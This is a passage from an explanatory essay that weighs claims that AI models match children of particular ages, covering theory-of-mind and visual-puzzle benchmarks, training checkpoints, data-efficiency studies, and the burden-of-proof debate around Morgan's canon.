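Newer studies test more than false beliefs. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned 46 kinds of psychological task into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English and gave them to 22 models. The early Llama 2 models got between 45% and 55% right, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, got more than 80%. The models often scored between 90% and 100% on the kinds of task from earlier benchmarks, so those tasks can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

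Tong and colleagues also arranged some of the tasks in the order in which children usually come to pass them, from infancy to about age six. An early one, See-Know, tests whether a child understands the link between seeing something and knowing about it. For instance, if only one of two girls has looked in a box, the child should say that only that girl knows what is inside. A later one concerns hidden emotions, as when a boy is sad but smiles so that his friends won't notice. GPT-5.1 did worse on the earlier task, scoring 62% on See-Know and 96% on hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older and much smaller model, showed a broader reversal of the children's order. Its scores on six tasks, from earliest to latest, were 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%.

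This is evidence against the claim that GPT-5.1 understands other minds as a child of any particular age does. A child who could explain a hidden emotion 96% of the time would hardly ever be wrong about who had seen into the box. The low score is more surprising because GPT-5.1 wrote most of the scenes, and Tong and colleagues revised or discarded questions when its answers differed from those of the human checkers. If anything, this should have helped GPT-5.1.

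But no children took CogToM. The ages come from studies in which an adult usually sat with a child and showed them real objects, and an early task may become harder as a written question with four options. The instructions told models to reply with only a letter, and GPT-5.1 might have scored higher on See-Know if it could have written out its reasoning. OpenAI has since released newer models, so 62% may be out of date.

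On the tasks about what another person can see or hear, the models' median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A test-taker who lacks an ability should score close to 25%, so the lower score suggests that the models favored a particular wrong option or misread the questions. The human checkers agreed with each other on all of these items, so the questions weren't ambiguous to adults. Tong and colleagues conclude that models have fundamental difficulty reasoning about perception. That may be right, but a prompt that allowed written reasoning would test this better.

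Recent models do well on false beliefs but aren't always perfect. *OmniToM* (2026) tests whether models can state explicitly what the characters in a story believe. On several measures for false-belief stories, GPT-5 scored between 86 and 90 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 86 and 97. Stating beliefs explicitly is harder than saying where Nadia will look, so scores below 100 don't mean that these models would fail the standard task.

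### Same score, same profile or same process

The claim that davinci-003 scored the same as nine-year-olds was wrong, or at least unsupported. It rested on a test without true-belief controls and a comparison with children who had taken a different test. The later claim that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds is more plausible, because GPT-4 passed most of Kosinski's stricter tasks and nearly all of Strachan and colleagues' standard tasks. But the evidence supports "at least six" better than "six", since adults also scored close to the maximum on the standard tasks.

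Kosinski's study couldn't show that any model had the same profile as a child, because both of its task types measured false beliefs. The studies with more tests provide evidence against a matching profile. GPT-4 was better than adults at spotting irony but worse at the original faux pas test. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also beat adults at sixth-order inferences, which involve six nested mental states. Yet GPT-4 struggled with an unfamiliar second-order story that the young children in van Duijn and colleagues' study handled better. GPT-5.1's scores on See-Know and hidden emotions also suggest a profile unlike a child's, subject to the doubts about CogToM's format.

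The claim that a model uses the same process as a child is the hardest to settle. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because some ask whether a model behaves like people, while others ask whether it carries out similar computations. They also argue that many tests measure other things besides theory of mind, so a low score may not be evidence on either question.

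Kosinski replies to his critics that if a model solves false-belief tasks without theory of mind, it must be using patterns in language that psychologists never noticed when they designed the tasks. Children might then be using the same patterns, and decades of research on them would need to be re-examined. He also gives a reason to expect a model to acquire something like theory of mind. People's words reflect their beliefs and feelings, he told PsyPost in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), so a model that predicts those words well has to model the mental processes behind them.

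Some critics argue that no computer can understand anything, because it only follows rules. The philosopher John Searle compared it to a person who answers questions in Chinese by following an instruction book, without knowing the language. Kosinski agrees that this person doesn't understand Chinese, but thinks the comparison fits a single neuron better than a whole network. Suppose someone replaced every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a small room, where an operator followed instructions and sent out exactly the same signals as the neuron it replaced. No operator would understand Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the whole system still would. If so, understanding must appear somewhere between one neuron and a complete brain, and we can't rule it out in a language model just because the model's parts are simple. He adds, following Turing, that for practical purposes it may not matter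 whether a machine has theory of mind or only behaves as though it does. Either way, a system that can track what people believe can comfort or deceive them.

The argument about neurons is a good answer to the claim that no computer could have theory of mind. It isn't evidence that GPT-4 has it, and Kosinski leaves that question to the reader. His dilemma is less convincing, because without measurement invariance a test can be valid for children and not for models. Ullman points out that children have encountered far less language than models have, and that we have reasons to think children and models are built differently. Van Duijn and colleagues add that children's scores on such tests correlate with many social abilities in everyday life, while researchers have barely begun to study what a model's score predicts.

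Still, critics who say that a model "just matches patterns" need to name a pattern and show that it predicts the model's mistakes. Ullman did this for davinci-003, and the true-belief controls supported him. The same explanation doesn't work for GPT-4's results in Kosinski's final study, because a model that always predicted a false belief would have solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75% of them. A subtler pattern could still explain those results. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, review the evidence and conclude that models perform much as people do but through fundamentally different internal processes. They base this partly on how brains and models develop, which makes a difference likely but doesn't identify the process a model uses to answer a question about Nadia.

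*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter replying to Kosinski's journal article, proposes tasks whose whole structure, not just the names and objects, differs from anything in the published literature. If a model failed these tasks while children passed, that would be good evidence that the model had relied on familiar story patterns. If the model passed, that explanation would be less likely, but Pang and colleagues would still want several independent kinds of evidence before crediting it with theory of mind.

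## Worked case: seeing as well as a three-year-old

Unlike Kosinski's claim, which placed a model too high, a well-known claim from January 2026 placed models low. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) reported that the best vision-language models consistently fail at basic visual tasks that even three-year-olds solve "effortlessly". They built a new benchmark, BabyVision, and tested 80 children as well as the models, which few people who make such claims do. But the children answered only 20 questions, and within six months newer models scored close to the adult level.

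### 388 questions for the models and 20 for the children

BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 types, each about a different picture. In one type, the test-taker follows tangled lines, for example to find which coloured bin a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core each go into. In another, the test-taker counts the cubes in a stack, including the hidden ones. Other types include mazes, matching shadows, and finding the odd one out in a grid of nearly identical drawings.

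Sixteen adults with university degrees got 94.1% of the questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the models, got 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%. The adults counted every stack of cubes correctly, while Gemini got 20.5% right. On tangled lines, the adults got 89.5% and Gemini got 13.2%. In the recycling picture, Gemini matched the cup to the apple core's bin and the apple core to the cup's, apparently because it switched lines where two of them crossed. These failures fit the near-chance scores on mental rotation in LEVANTE-bench.

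The comparison with children comes from a separate set of 20 questions. Chen and colleagues gave it to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, and allowed them one 45-minute class period. The children's scores appear only in a chart. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate values for most of the bars. The table compares these values with the scores on the full benchmark.

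| Group or model | 20 questions (%, approximate) | All 388 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 40 | – |
| Six-year-olds | 65 | – |
| Twelve-year-olds | 88 | – |
| Adults | – | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 45 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 14.2 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 16.2 |

The three-year-olds got about 60% of their questions wrong, so the tasks weren't effortless for them, and the headline is wrong to say that toddlers handle them easily. Their score may understate how well they see, though. The questions in the full benchmark average 26 words, so an adult presumably had to read them out, and 45 minutes is a long time for a three-year-old to concentrate. These task demands probably affected the youngest children most.

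### How much a 20-question test can show

Chen and colleagues say that Gemini was the only model consistently above the three-year-olds. On 20 questions, a lead of five percentage points is one extra right answer. If we treat the 20 questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a 45% score is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 45% gives a range from 23% to 67%, which includes the averages of both the three-year-olds and the six-year-olds. Gemini did beat the three-year-olds on these particular questions, but that says little about whether it would beat them on another 20 of the same kind.

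Testing more children on the same questions wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Some of that uncertainty cancels out if the same questions are hard for both the model and the children. In LEVANTE-bench, difficulty for models and children matched only weakly within tasks, so counting on this here would be unwise.

The claim that most models did worse than three-year-olds has better support. GPT-5.2's 20% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the 20-point gap is more than twice that. Grok 4 got about one question right. But the result applies only to children from one school and models that had to answer from the picture alone.

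The test would need about 400 questions, roughly the size of the full benchmark, to bring the standard error for Gemini down to 2.5 points. A five-point lead would then be fairly convincing. No three-year-old would answer that many questions, but researchers could give different questions to different children and combine the answers with item response theory, as LEVANTE does.

### Six months later

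In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. The accompanying results table (Kimi, 2026) gives BabyVision scores for models that could write and run Python code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 90.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 got 81.2%, while Opus 4.5 had scored 14.2% without code in January.

Scores without code are lower. In August Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published results for Qwen3.8-27B with and without code. In November *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3 without any tools.

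| Model | No tools (%) | With code (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 | 55.1 | 85.7 | Zhan and colleagues; Kimi |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9 | Kimi |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5 | Kimi |

None of these scores can be matched to an age, because the children took the smaller set of 20. All four models in the earlier table did worse on that set than on the full benchmark, GPT-5.2 by about 14 points. Kimi K3's 55.1% on the full benchmark falls between the averages of the three-year-olds and the six-year-olds, but if its score dropped as much as GPT-5.2's on the smaller set, it would be about 41%, level with the three-year-olds. The children also couldn't use a computer to run code.

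Fable 5 with Python missed only about 37 of 388 questions. To do as badly as the three-year-olds, it would have to miss 12 of the children's 20 questions. Unless those questions were far harder, it would almost certainly beat the children. So the claim that "the best models see less well than three-year-olds" was out of date by July for models using code. The published scores don't show whether it still held for models without code.

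*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The paper combined results from 55 benchmarks, including BabyVision, into scores for broader abilities. Astra got 96.0% on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, where people got 95.8%, and 86.1% on telling similar images apart, where people got 96.5%. Fable 5 got only 70.0% on telling similar images apart, despite getting 90.5% on BabyVision with Python. The questions and settings differ, so Fable 5's two scores don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason not to treat the BabyVision score as a measure of vision in general.

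### Whether using a tool counts

In the puzzle with one odd drawing in a grid, a model with Python can cut the picture into squares, subtract each square from its neighbours and pick the one that differs most. The model still has to recognise the grid and work out what to compare, but the program does the comparing, which is what the puzzle was meant to test. Similarly, a short program can find the way through a maze once the walls have been turned into numbers.

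Whether the use of code should count depends on the claim. For software meant to find scratches on circuit boards, the score with code is the right one because what matters is whether the whole system finds them. The claim that a model sees as well as a child is about what the model can tell from looking, so the score without code is more relevant.

Some aids are closer to what children already do when they lean in to look at a small drawing or follow a line with a finger. Letting a model enlarge part of a picture seems a fair equivalent of leaning in, because the model still has to recognise what is there. Tracing is much like following a line with a finger if the model draws its own path over the picture, but not if a program computes the path. A fair report would therefore give separate scores for a model with no aids, with enlargement only and with code.

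### Why the scores rose

Code explains only part of the rise. Without code, Qwen3.6-27B got 28.9% and Qwen3.8-27B, a model of the same size, got 65.7%, a gain of 37 points. Code added another 20 points for Qwen3.8-27B but only 6 for Qwen3.7-Plus, which did almost as well without code, so the benefit also depends on how well a model uses the tool.

Training on puzzles like BabyVision's would explain the 37-point gain better than a general improvement in vision would, though Qwen doesn't report such training. A general improvement would probably have shown up on ERQA too, a test of visual reasoning for robots. The newer model gained only 3 points there, although its predecessor's 62.5% had left plenty of room to improve.

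Chen and colleagues tried such training themselves. They collected 1,400 further puzzles in much the same way as the benchmark's and trained a small Qwen model on them, rewarding right answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on completing flat patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but it did slightly worse on following lines and paths. The training took only about three days on eight processors, and a large company could do far more. Anyone can download the benchmark, so its questions may also have ended up in later models' training data. Several of the researchers worked at Alibaba or Moonshot, so both companies knew from the start what the benchmark contained, though that isn't evidence that either trained on the questions.

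Another possible cause is how the picture reaches the model. A vision-language model converts an image into visual tokens, each covering a small patch, and fine details can blur together within a patch. Zhan and colleagues resized each picture to suit its level of detail, and Kimi K3's score on BabyVision rose from 55.1% to 74.1% with no code and no change to the model. With a zoom tool as well, K3 reached 80.8%. Resizing added less than 2 points on average across 29 benchmarks, so BabyVision seems unusually sensitive to it.

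They also made strips of between 6 and 20 objects, spread across ten tokens, and asked a Qwen model to count them. It was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer than ten objects, 27% of the time when there were ten, and never when there were more. A simple classifier they trained on the same visual tokens got every count right. The classifier had an easier job, because it only had to choose among seven numbers, but the tokens evidently contained information about the count that the model wasn't using.

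This weakens the explanation that Chen and colleagues gave in January. They argued that models translate a picture into something like words before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of a line. They thought progress might require new kinds of model. But if this loss were the whole problem, changing the size of the picture shouldn't have added 19 points. Their explanation may still be right for some puzzles. Following a line is hard to put into words, and that skill didn't improve when they trained a model to reason in words.

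The published scores come from different models, testers and settings, so subtracting one score from another can't show how much each of these causes contributed to the rise. A tester would have to run an old and a new model on the same questions and change one thing at a time. The test would also need types of puzzle that BabyVision doesn't include, not just new questions of the existing types, because a model that has practised on thousands of tangled lines will do well on a new tangle. Children would have to answer the new puzzles too, to show whether they are as hard as the existing ones.

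| Comparison | What a large difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| New model with and without code | The tool produces much of the score |
| New model with original and resized pictures | The way the picture is presented was hiding an ability |
| New model on public questions and on new ones of the same types | It has learned particular answers |
| New model on familiar types and on new types that children find equally hard | It has practised these kinds of puzzle |
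| Old and new models on the new types, without code and with the same picture settings | The new model is better at visual reasoning in general |

Only the last row bears on a claim about seeing. Moonshot's table gives a hint of how models might do on a different test. On PerceptionBench, the company's own test of basic visual perception, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all scored between 57% and 60%, according to Kimi. PerceptionBench may be harder than BabyVision, and the table has no scores from children or adults to settle that.

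### Puzzles for schoolchildren and the abilities of infants

Chen and colleagues describe BabyVision as a test of abilities that people develop before language, but it includes tasks that no infant can do, such as finding the shortest route on a metro map, working out how a flat shape folds into a cube, and recognising letters and numbers. The adults tested scored only 77.8% on the cube task. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that infants can tell shapes apart, follow moving objects and expect a hidden object to still exist. However, they chose their types of puzzle using textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar pictures.

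The children's scores are also evidence against the description. They rose from about 40% at age three to about 88% at age twelve. If the test measured abilities that are complete before children talk, three-year-olds should have done nearly as well as twelve-year-olds. Task demands may explain some of the younger children's failures, but then a model's low score might also have causes other than poor vision.

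These puzzles may well require the abilities of infancy. Someone will fail the metro map if they can't keep track of one line among several, or if they follow the lines perfectly but don't know how to compare routes. To find out which problem a model has, a tester could mark a single route on the same map as a control and ask only where it ends.

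## Comparing how models and children learn

A model and a typical six-year-old could get the same score on every puzzle in a test and still have learned to solve them in very different ways. This difference matters for the claim that a model uses the same process as a child. Researchers have tested that claim by looking at the order in which a model's abilities appear, how much it learns from the words and sights available to a child, and whether it can find things out for itself.

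### The order in which abilities appear

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Giving every checkpoint the same test is a little like testing one child every few months.

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to trace models' development. It introduced 1,220 multiple-choice questions based on Piaget's stages and converted models' scores into ages using questionnaires from people aged 6 to 20. OPT 6.7B, an older open model, was placed at 6.5 years, GPT-3.5 at 16.1 and GPT-4 at 20.0. These were separate, finished models rather than checkpoints of one model, so the ages don't show how any one of them developed.

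OPT's answers were also unlike those of a 6.5-year-old. After a correction for guessing, it scored 64% on simple associations such as the colour of snow, but about zero on questions such as whether a ball is still on the table when a cloth covers it. Piaget thought children learn before they are two that a hidden object still exists. OPT had no training in answering questions, so the wording may have lowered its scores, but it is unclear what the age of 6.5 describes.

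*Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* tested 1,232 checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes. The models' grammar improved mostly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens of training text, and their ability to complete abstract patterns improved mostly between 1 billion and 20 billion. Children also learn to talk before they are good at such patterns, and the researchers cautiously call the match weak.

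Two abilities can appear in only two orders, so a model has an even chance of matching the order in children by luck. Six abilities can appear in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders, so a match would be much stronger evidence. Testing eight sizes of model adds less evidence than it seems to, because all of them read the same text in the same sequence.

A match may also show only that easy things come before hard ones, which is true of almost any learner. Testing whether one ability depends on another can help. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, did this with false-belief stories. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The model then completes "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from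 the". The researchers also asked about plain facts, such as where the object was at the end and who had moved it. They call tracking these facts situation modelling, and without it there is no good way to work out what David believes.

The tests covered checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The Pythia models never did better than chance on false beliefs, whatever their size. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, situation modelling generally improved earlier than false-belief performance and reached a higher level. One would expect the same order in a child, though no children took these tests.

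Other answers from the same model are inconsistent with this account. It usually identified who had moved the object, but when asked who had originally put it in place, it tended to name the mover again. When asked where Marta thinks the wine is, it favoured the garage, even though Marta had put the wine in the fridge herself. A child who had answered the question about David correctly by following the story would be unlikely to get the one about Marta wrong.

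The word "thinks" probably explains some of this. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same set of stories to 17 models and to OLMo 2 checkpoints. The table shows the percentage of right answers from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at the end of its main training.

| Story | "David goes to get the wine from the" | "David thinks the wine is in the" |
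|---|---|---|
| David didn't see the move | 54 | 94 |
| David saw the move | 90 | 19 |

With "thinks", the model nearly always answers as though David is wrong. People tend to say "David thinks it's in the garage" when he is mistaken or they aren't sure, and "David knows" when he is right, so a model could pick up the association from ordinary text. To test this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured how a smaller OLMo 2 model's internal activity differed between the two wordings, then added that difference to its activity while it read stories without "thinks". The model answered more false-belief questions correctly and more true-belief questions incorrectly, which is good evidence that the wording drives the answers.

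Adults also found the true-belief stories slightly harder, so the model's pattern has something in common with people's. But young children usually find true beliefs easier, and the opposite pattern was stronger in larger models. Like Qwen-7B-Chat's reversed order on CogToM, this is evidence against the claim that a model is passing through a child's stages.

The checkpoints also show that OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training data, but needed 12.5% to do better than chance on a false-belief test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe this as about 25 times as long, although their percentages give a ratio of 250. The exact ratio probably matters little, because Hu and Frank found that the timing also depends on how a researcher tests for an ability.

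### Learning from the words a child hears

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. The BabyLM challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from much less text. Entrants train models on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) compares the best entries with related studies. It estimates that a child has heard roughly 50 million words by age five, the age at which several studies suggest that children handle syntax much as adults do.

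The usual test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The best entry, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual adults score around 90%.

Models did worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, not "is", even though "is" comes first. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words averaged 65% on a test of constructions like this, where guessing gives 50%. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

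Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level. The comparison favors the models in one way, because most of them go through their text 3 to 10 times. Ten passes over 100 million words make a billion words, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. Much of the text also differs from what a child hears. Speech to children made up only about 10% of the training data for GPT-BERT, which won in 2024.

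In other ways the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. They can't hear tone of voice or see what people are talking about. The human baseline comes from 20 adults, who judged 335 pairs each, and no five-year-olds took BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues think adult scores are a fair baseline because five-year-olds already process syntax like adults. But a child can do well in an experiment designed for children and still struggle to judge thousands of odd sentences, so BLiMP alone can't show that these models are below a five-year-old's level.

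BLiMP also seems to be a poor test of how much more data a model needs. GPT-4 scored 85% on it in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, about the same as GPT-BERT, although GPT-4 had learned from far more text and wrote fluent English. The two studies may have run the test differently, but if so much extra text doesn't close the gap with adults, a lack of text is probably not the main cause. Small models' failures at forming questions are better evidence that they haven't learned what children learn.

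If models learned language as children do, we might expect them to learn more from speech to children than from an encyclopedia. The results are mixed. A GPT-2 model trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another study, a collection made up mostly of speech worked better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues think this points to a difference in how children and models compute. That may be right, but researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech directed at them. Tsimane children, who grow up in a society of foragers and farmers, hear very little of it.

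The BabyLM results don't settle whether children need inborn knowledge of what grammars are like to learn a language. Chomsky held that they do, because they hear too little language to work out its grammar otherwise. Some researchers say that language models have refuted him by learning grammar without such knowledge, but the models that write fluently were trained on far more language than any child hears. The results don't show that Chomsky was right either, because a better method might succeed with the same 50 million words.

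Few of these studies compare the models' answers with children's. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in Mandarin in *ChineseDevBench*, using eight tasks that covered word meanings, word associations and other skills. They trained GPT-2 models on about 100 million tokens, roughly what a child encounters by early adolescence, and arranged the material by age. On most tasks the models' answers became more like people's as training went on, but developmental age didn't predict performance. So we can't assume that a model trained on the material up to a given age will answer like a child of that age.

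### Learning from what a child sees

Children usually learn the word "cup" when there are cups around. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin and colleagues trained vision-language models on 863 hours of video and accompanying speech from cameras that infants and toddlers wore on their heads. They then tested whether the models could match words and sentences to the right pictures, using about 3,700 questions with two choices each. Each model's test used only words from its own training data.

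The researchers tried two kinds of model. CLIP+ learns to match pictures with text, and LLaVA learns to write captions. They also trained both on similar amounts of other material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training material | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Video from children's head cameras | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Video from adults' wearable cameras | 50.8 | 49.3 |
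| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Pictures with captions | 66.5 | 61.9 |

Parents often say things like "Where did you put it?" or talk about lunch instead of describing what a child is seeing. The speech in the children's videos matched the pictures hardly better than random pairings would. To test whether this weak match was the problem, Lin and colleagues attached more and more of the captions to the wrong pictures. CLIP+'s score fell from 66.5% with every caption in place to 61.2% with three-quarters of them shuffled, and to chance when all were shuffled. So the match between words and pictures matters, although the model could learn something even when most captions were wrong.

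Lin and colleagues trained their model on 863 hours of video, which they describe as comparable in scale to a young child's experience. But a child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets through that many hours in about ten weeks, and few children understand much at that age. The video also comes from many different homes, so the model lacked a child's repeated exposure to one home and one family. Frank, Tan and colleagues' model, which was trained on nearly three times as much video of this kind, scored well above chance on LEVANTE's vocabulary task. The two models were given different tests, but that result suggests that models can learn some words from such video.

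The main results show that these two methods learn very little from this amount of video. They include no scores from children, so they can't show how far ahead a child would be.

*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on recordings from three infants and tested it on ten tasks adapted from a clinical assessment for young children. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at some of them, including tasks with numbers, but it had been trained on more than 100,000 examples in the same formats, and GPT-4o had not. The researchers also used models trained on other data to pick out the moments when speech and picture matched, which is help that a baby doesn't get. The study includes no children's scores for comparison. Its results therefore support a claim about training small models for particular tasks better than one about learning like an infant.

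### Exploring and inventing

Children also choose some of their own evidence. A toddler who repeatedly drops a spoon from a high chair is running a sort of experiment, while a language model in its main training processes whatever text it is given.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the deepest difference between children and language models is that children discover things, while models pass on what people have already discovered. She, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy describe the models as "powerful new cultural technologies", comparable to writing, print and libraries. In 2023 the three reported an experiment on finding new uses for objects, described in Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task*. In one problem, children aged three to seven had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is the object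 usually associated with drawing, but the teapot is the right choice because it has a round base to trace. The children were right about 85% of the time. GPT-4, which got the problems in writing, was right 76% of the time, and the other models did considerably worse.

"Trounce" is a strong word for a gap of nine percentage points, though it fits the weaker models better. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result doesn't show how a model from late 2026 would perform. The test also involves little exploring, since the child picks the teapot from three options without trying it out. A model could make the same choice from reading about teapots.

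A closer test would give the child and the model an unfamiliar machine and let each decide what to try. The tester could count how many tries each needs to work out what activates it, then change the machine and count again. Three on-off switches have only eight combinations, and a learner who chooses well will need fewer than eight tries. The tester could also count how many tries random choices take, as a baseline.

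ChatGPT came up with the main idea in Liam Price's solution to an Erdős problem, so Big Think's further claim that models "do not introduce novel ideas" is no longer tenable in general. Big Think also says that a model in a world where only birds could fly would never think of an aeroplane. A mathematical proof doesn't refute the narrower claim that children learn about the physical world by acting on it and that language models mostly don't. Equally, a model that had trouble with a new toy might still be able to do mathematics. Gopnik told Big Think that AI would need active, curious experimentation in the real world, and that robotics had only made a start on this. She returned to the comparison in her July 2026 essay about the golem and the stone soup.

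### Learning efficiency and present ability

Learning efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, while present ability is what it can do now. A pianist who needed twenty years to learn a sonata may play it better than one who needed two. Even if a model needed a million times as many examples as a seven-year-old to learn arithmetic, that wouldn't by itself show that the model is below a seven-year-old's level.

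Lin and colleagues' models scored little better than chance, but ready-made models trained on large amounts of web data scored between 79% and 93% on the same kind of test. The ready-made models learned from far more captioned pictures than a child sees, but they can usually match words to the right pictures. The paper's statement that children surpass today's best models at grounding language may be true of learning from everyday experience, but supporting it as a claim about present ability would require children's scores on the same pictures.

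The evidence on how much data children and models need supports the claim that babies are better learners than AI, at least for language. Michael Frank's comparison of toddlers with GPT-2 also favoured the toddlers. Evolution has shaped a newborn's brain, while a model usually starts from random numbers, so counting only the words since birth may make the child look more efficient than it is. Even so, the child needs fewer words. Only tests of the finished model can settle claims that it gets the same arithmetic score as seven-year-olds or has the same mixture of strong and weak abilities.

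Some people claim that a model that now does what four-year-olds do will next do what five-year-olds do. This assumes that the model acquires abilities in the same order as children, and the evidence for that is weak even in the few open models whose checkpoints researchers have tested. Outside researchers can't run the same test on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't publish its checkpoints.

The amount of text a model needs to learn a language sometimes limits what it can do now. BabyBabelLM, a collection of texts suitable for children in more than 45 languages, has only about a million words for some of those languages. If that were nearly all the text available in a language, a model that needed billions of words would speak it badly, even if it spoke English well.

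A claim can also be about the ability to learn. "It picks up a new game as fast as an eight-year-old" describes the finished model, and the amount of text it was trained on doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A tester could invent a board game, give the model and some eight-year-olds the same rules and ten practice rounds, and compare how well they play the eleventh.

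## Who has to prove the claim, and how much proof is enough

Suppose the model plays the eleventh round of that invented board game about as well as the eight-year-olds do. One observer concludes that the model learns games as fast as the children do, while another suspects that its training data included a similar game. Whoever has the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses the argument if the evidence is missing.

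Researchers who study animals have long argued about who has to prove a claim about an animal's abilities, and their answers apply to language models too. Some say that anyone who credits an animal with an ability must prove it. Others say that anyone who denies the ability must equally prove their claim. A few argue that the amount of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Morgan's canon

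In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. His dog, for example, opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and could have learned the trick by trial and error, so under the canon Morgan couldn't conclude that it understood latches. By the same rule, someone who says that GPT-4 understands false beliefs must first show that it didn't just learn the answers from similar stories.

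The case of Clever Hans shows why researchers wanted such a rule. Mitchell recounts that three years before Pfungst published his findings, an official study concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine, and most experts believed it.

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick finds that researchers use the rule in several ways, which would lead to different verdicts on GPT-4's 75% in Kosinski's final study. Early twentieth-century behaviourists read it as a ban on explaining any animal's behaviour by thoughts or beliefs. Under what Fitzpatrick calls the Conservative Canon, we would conclude that GPT-4 had learned the answers, if that explanation fits the data. Under the Restraining Canon, we would only avoid crediting GPT-4 with understanding for now. The mildest version only warns students not to be gullible.

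The Conservative Canon has the worst consequences, because it draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. Fitzpatrick's example is Karl von Frisch, who needed decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell each other where food is. Throughout that time there was a less sophisticated explanation, that bees follow the scent of those returning. If von Frisch had accepted it, he might never have discovered the dance. Fitzpatrick adds that an explanation accepted by default gets little scrutiny. The claim that a language model has just memorised the answers often gets just as little.

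Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth" (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), although defenders of his canon often say that it favours the simpler explanation. It's also unclear which explanation is simpler. To explain GPT-4's score by learned answers, we have to assume that its training data contained suitable patterns for both the false-belief stories and the true-belief controls. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that simplicity can decide between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and we may learn more about the behaviour from one of them.

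The encyclopedia describes a narrower use of the canon that survives these objections. If researchers already know that a species can learn by association, they have a good reason to rule out association as the explanation before inferring anything more sophisticated. Language models are likewise known to learn test answers, so it is fair to ask whoever makes the claim to rule out learned answers first. It is not fair to assume that learned answers explain the result until they do so.

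### Denials need evidence too

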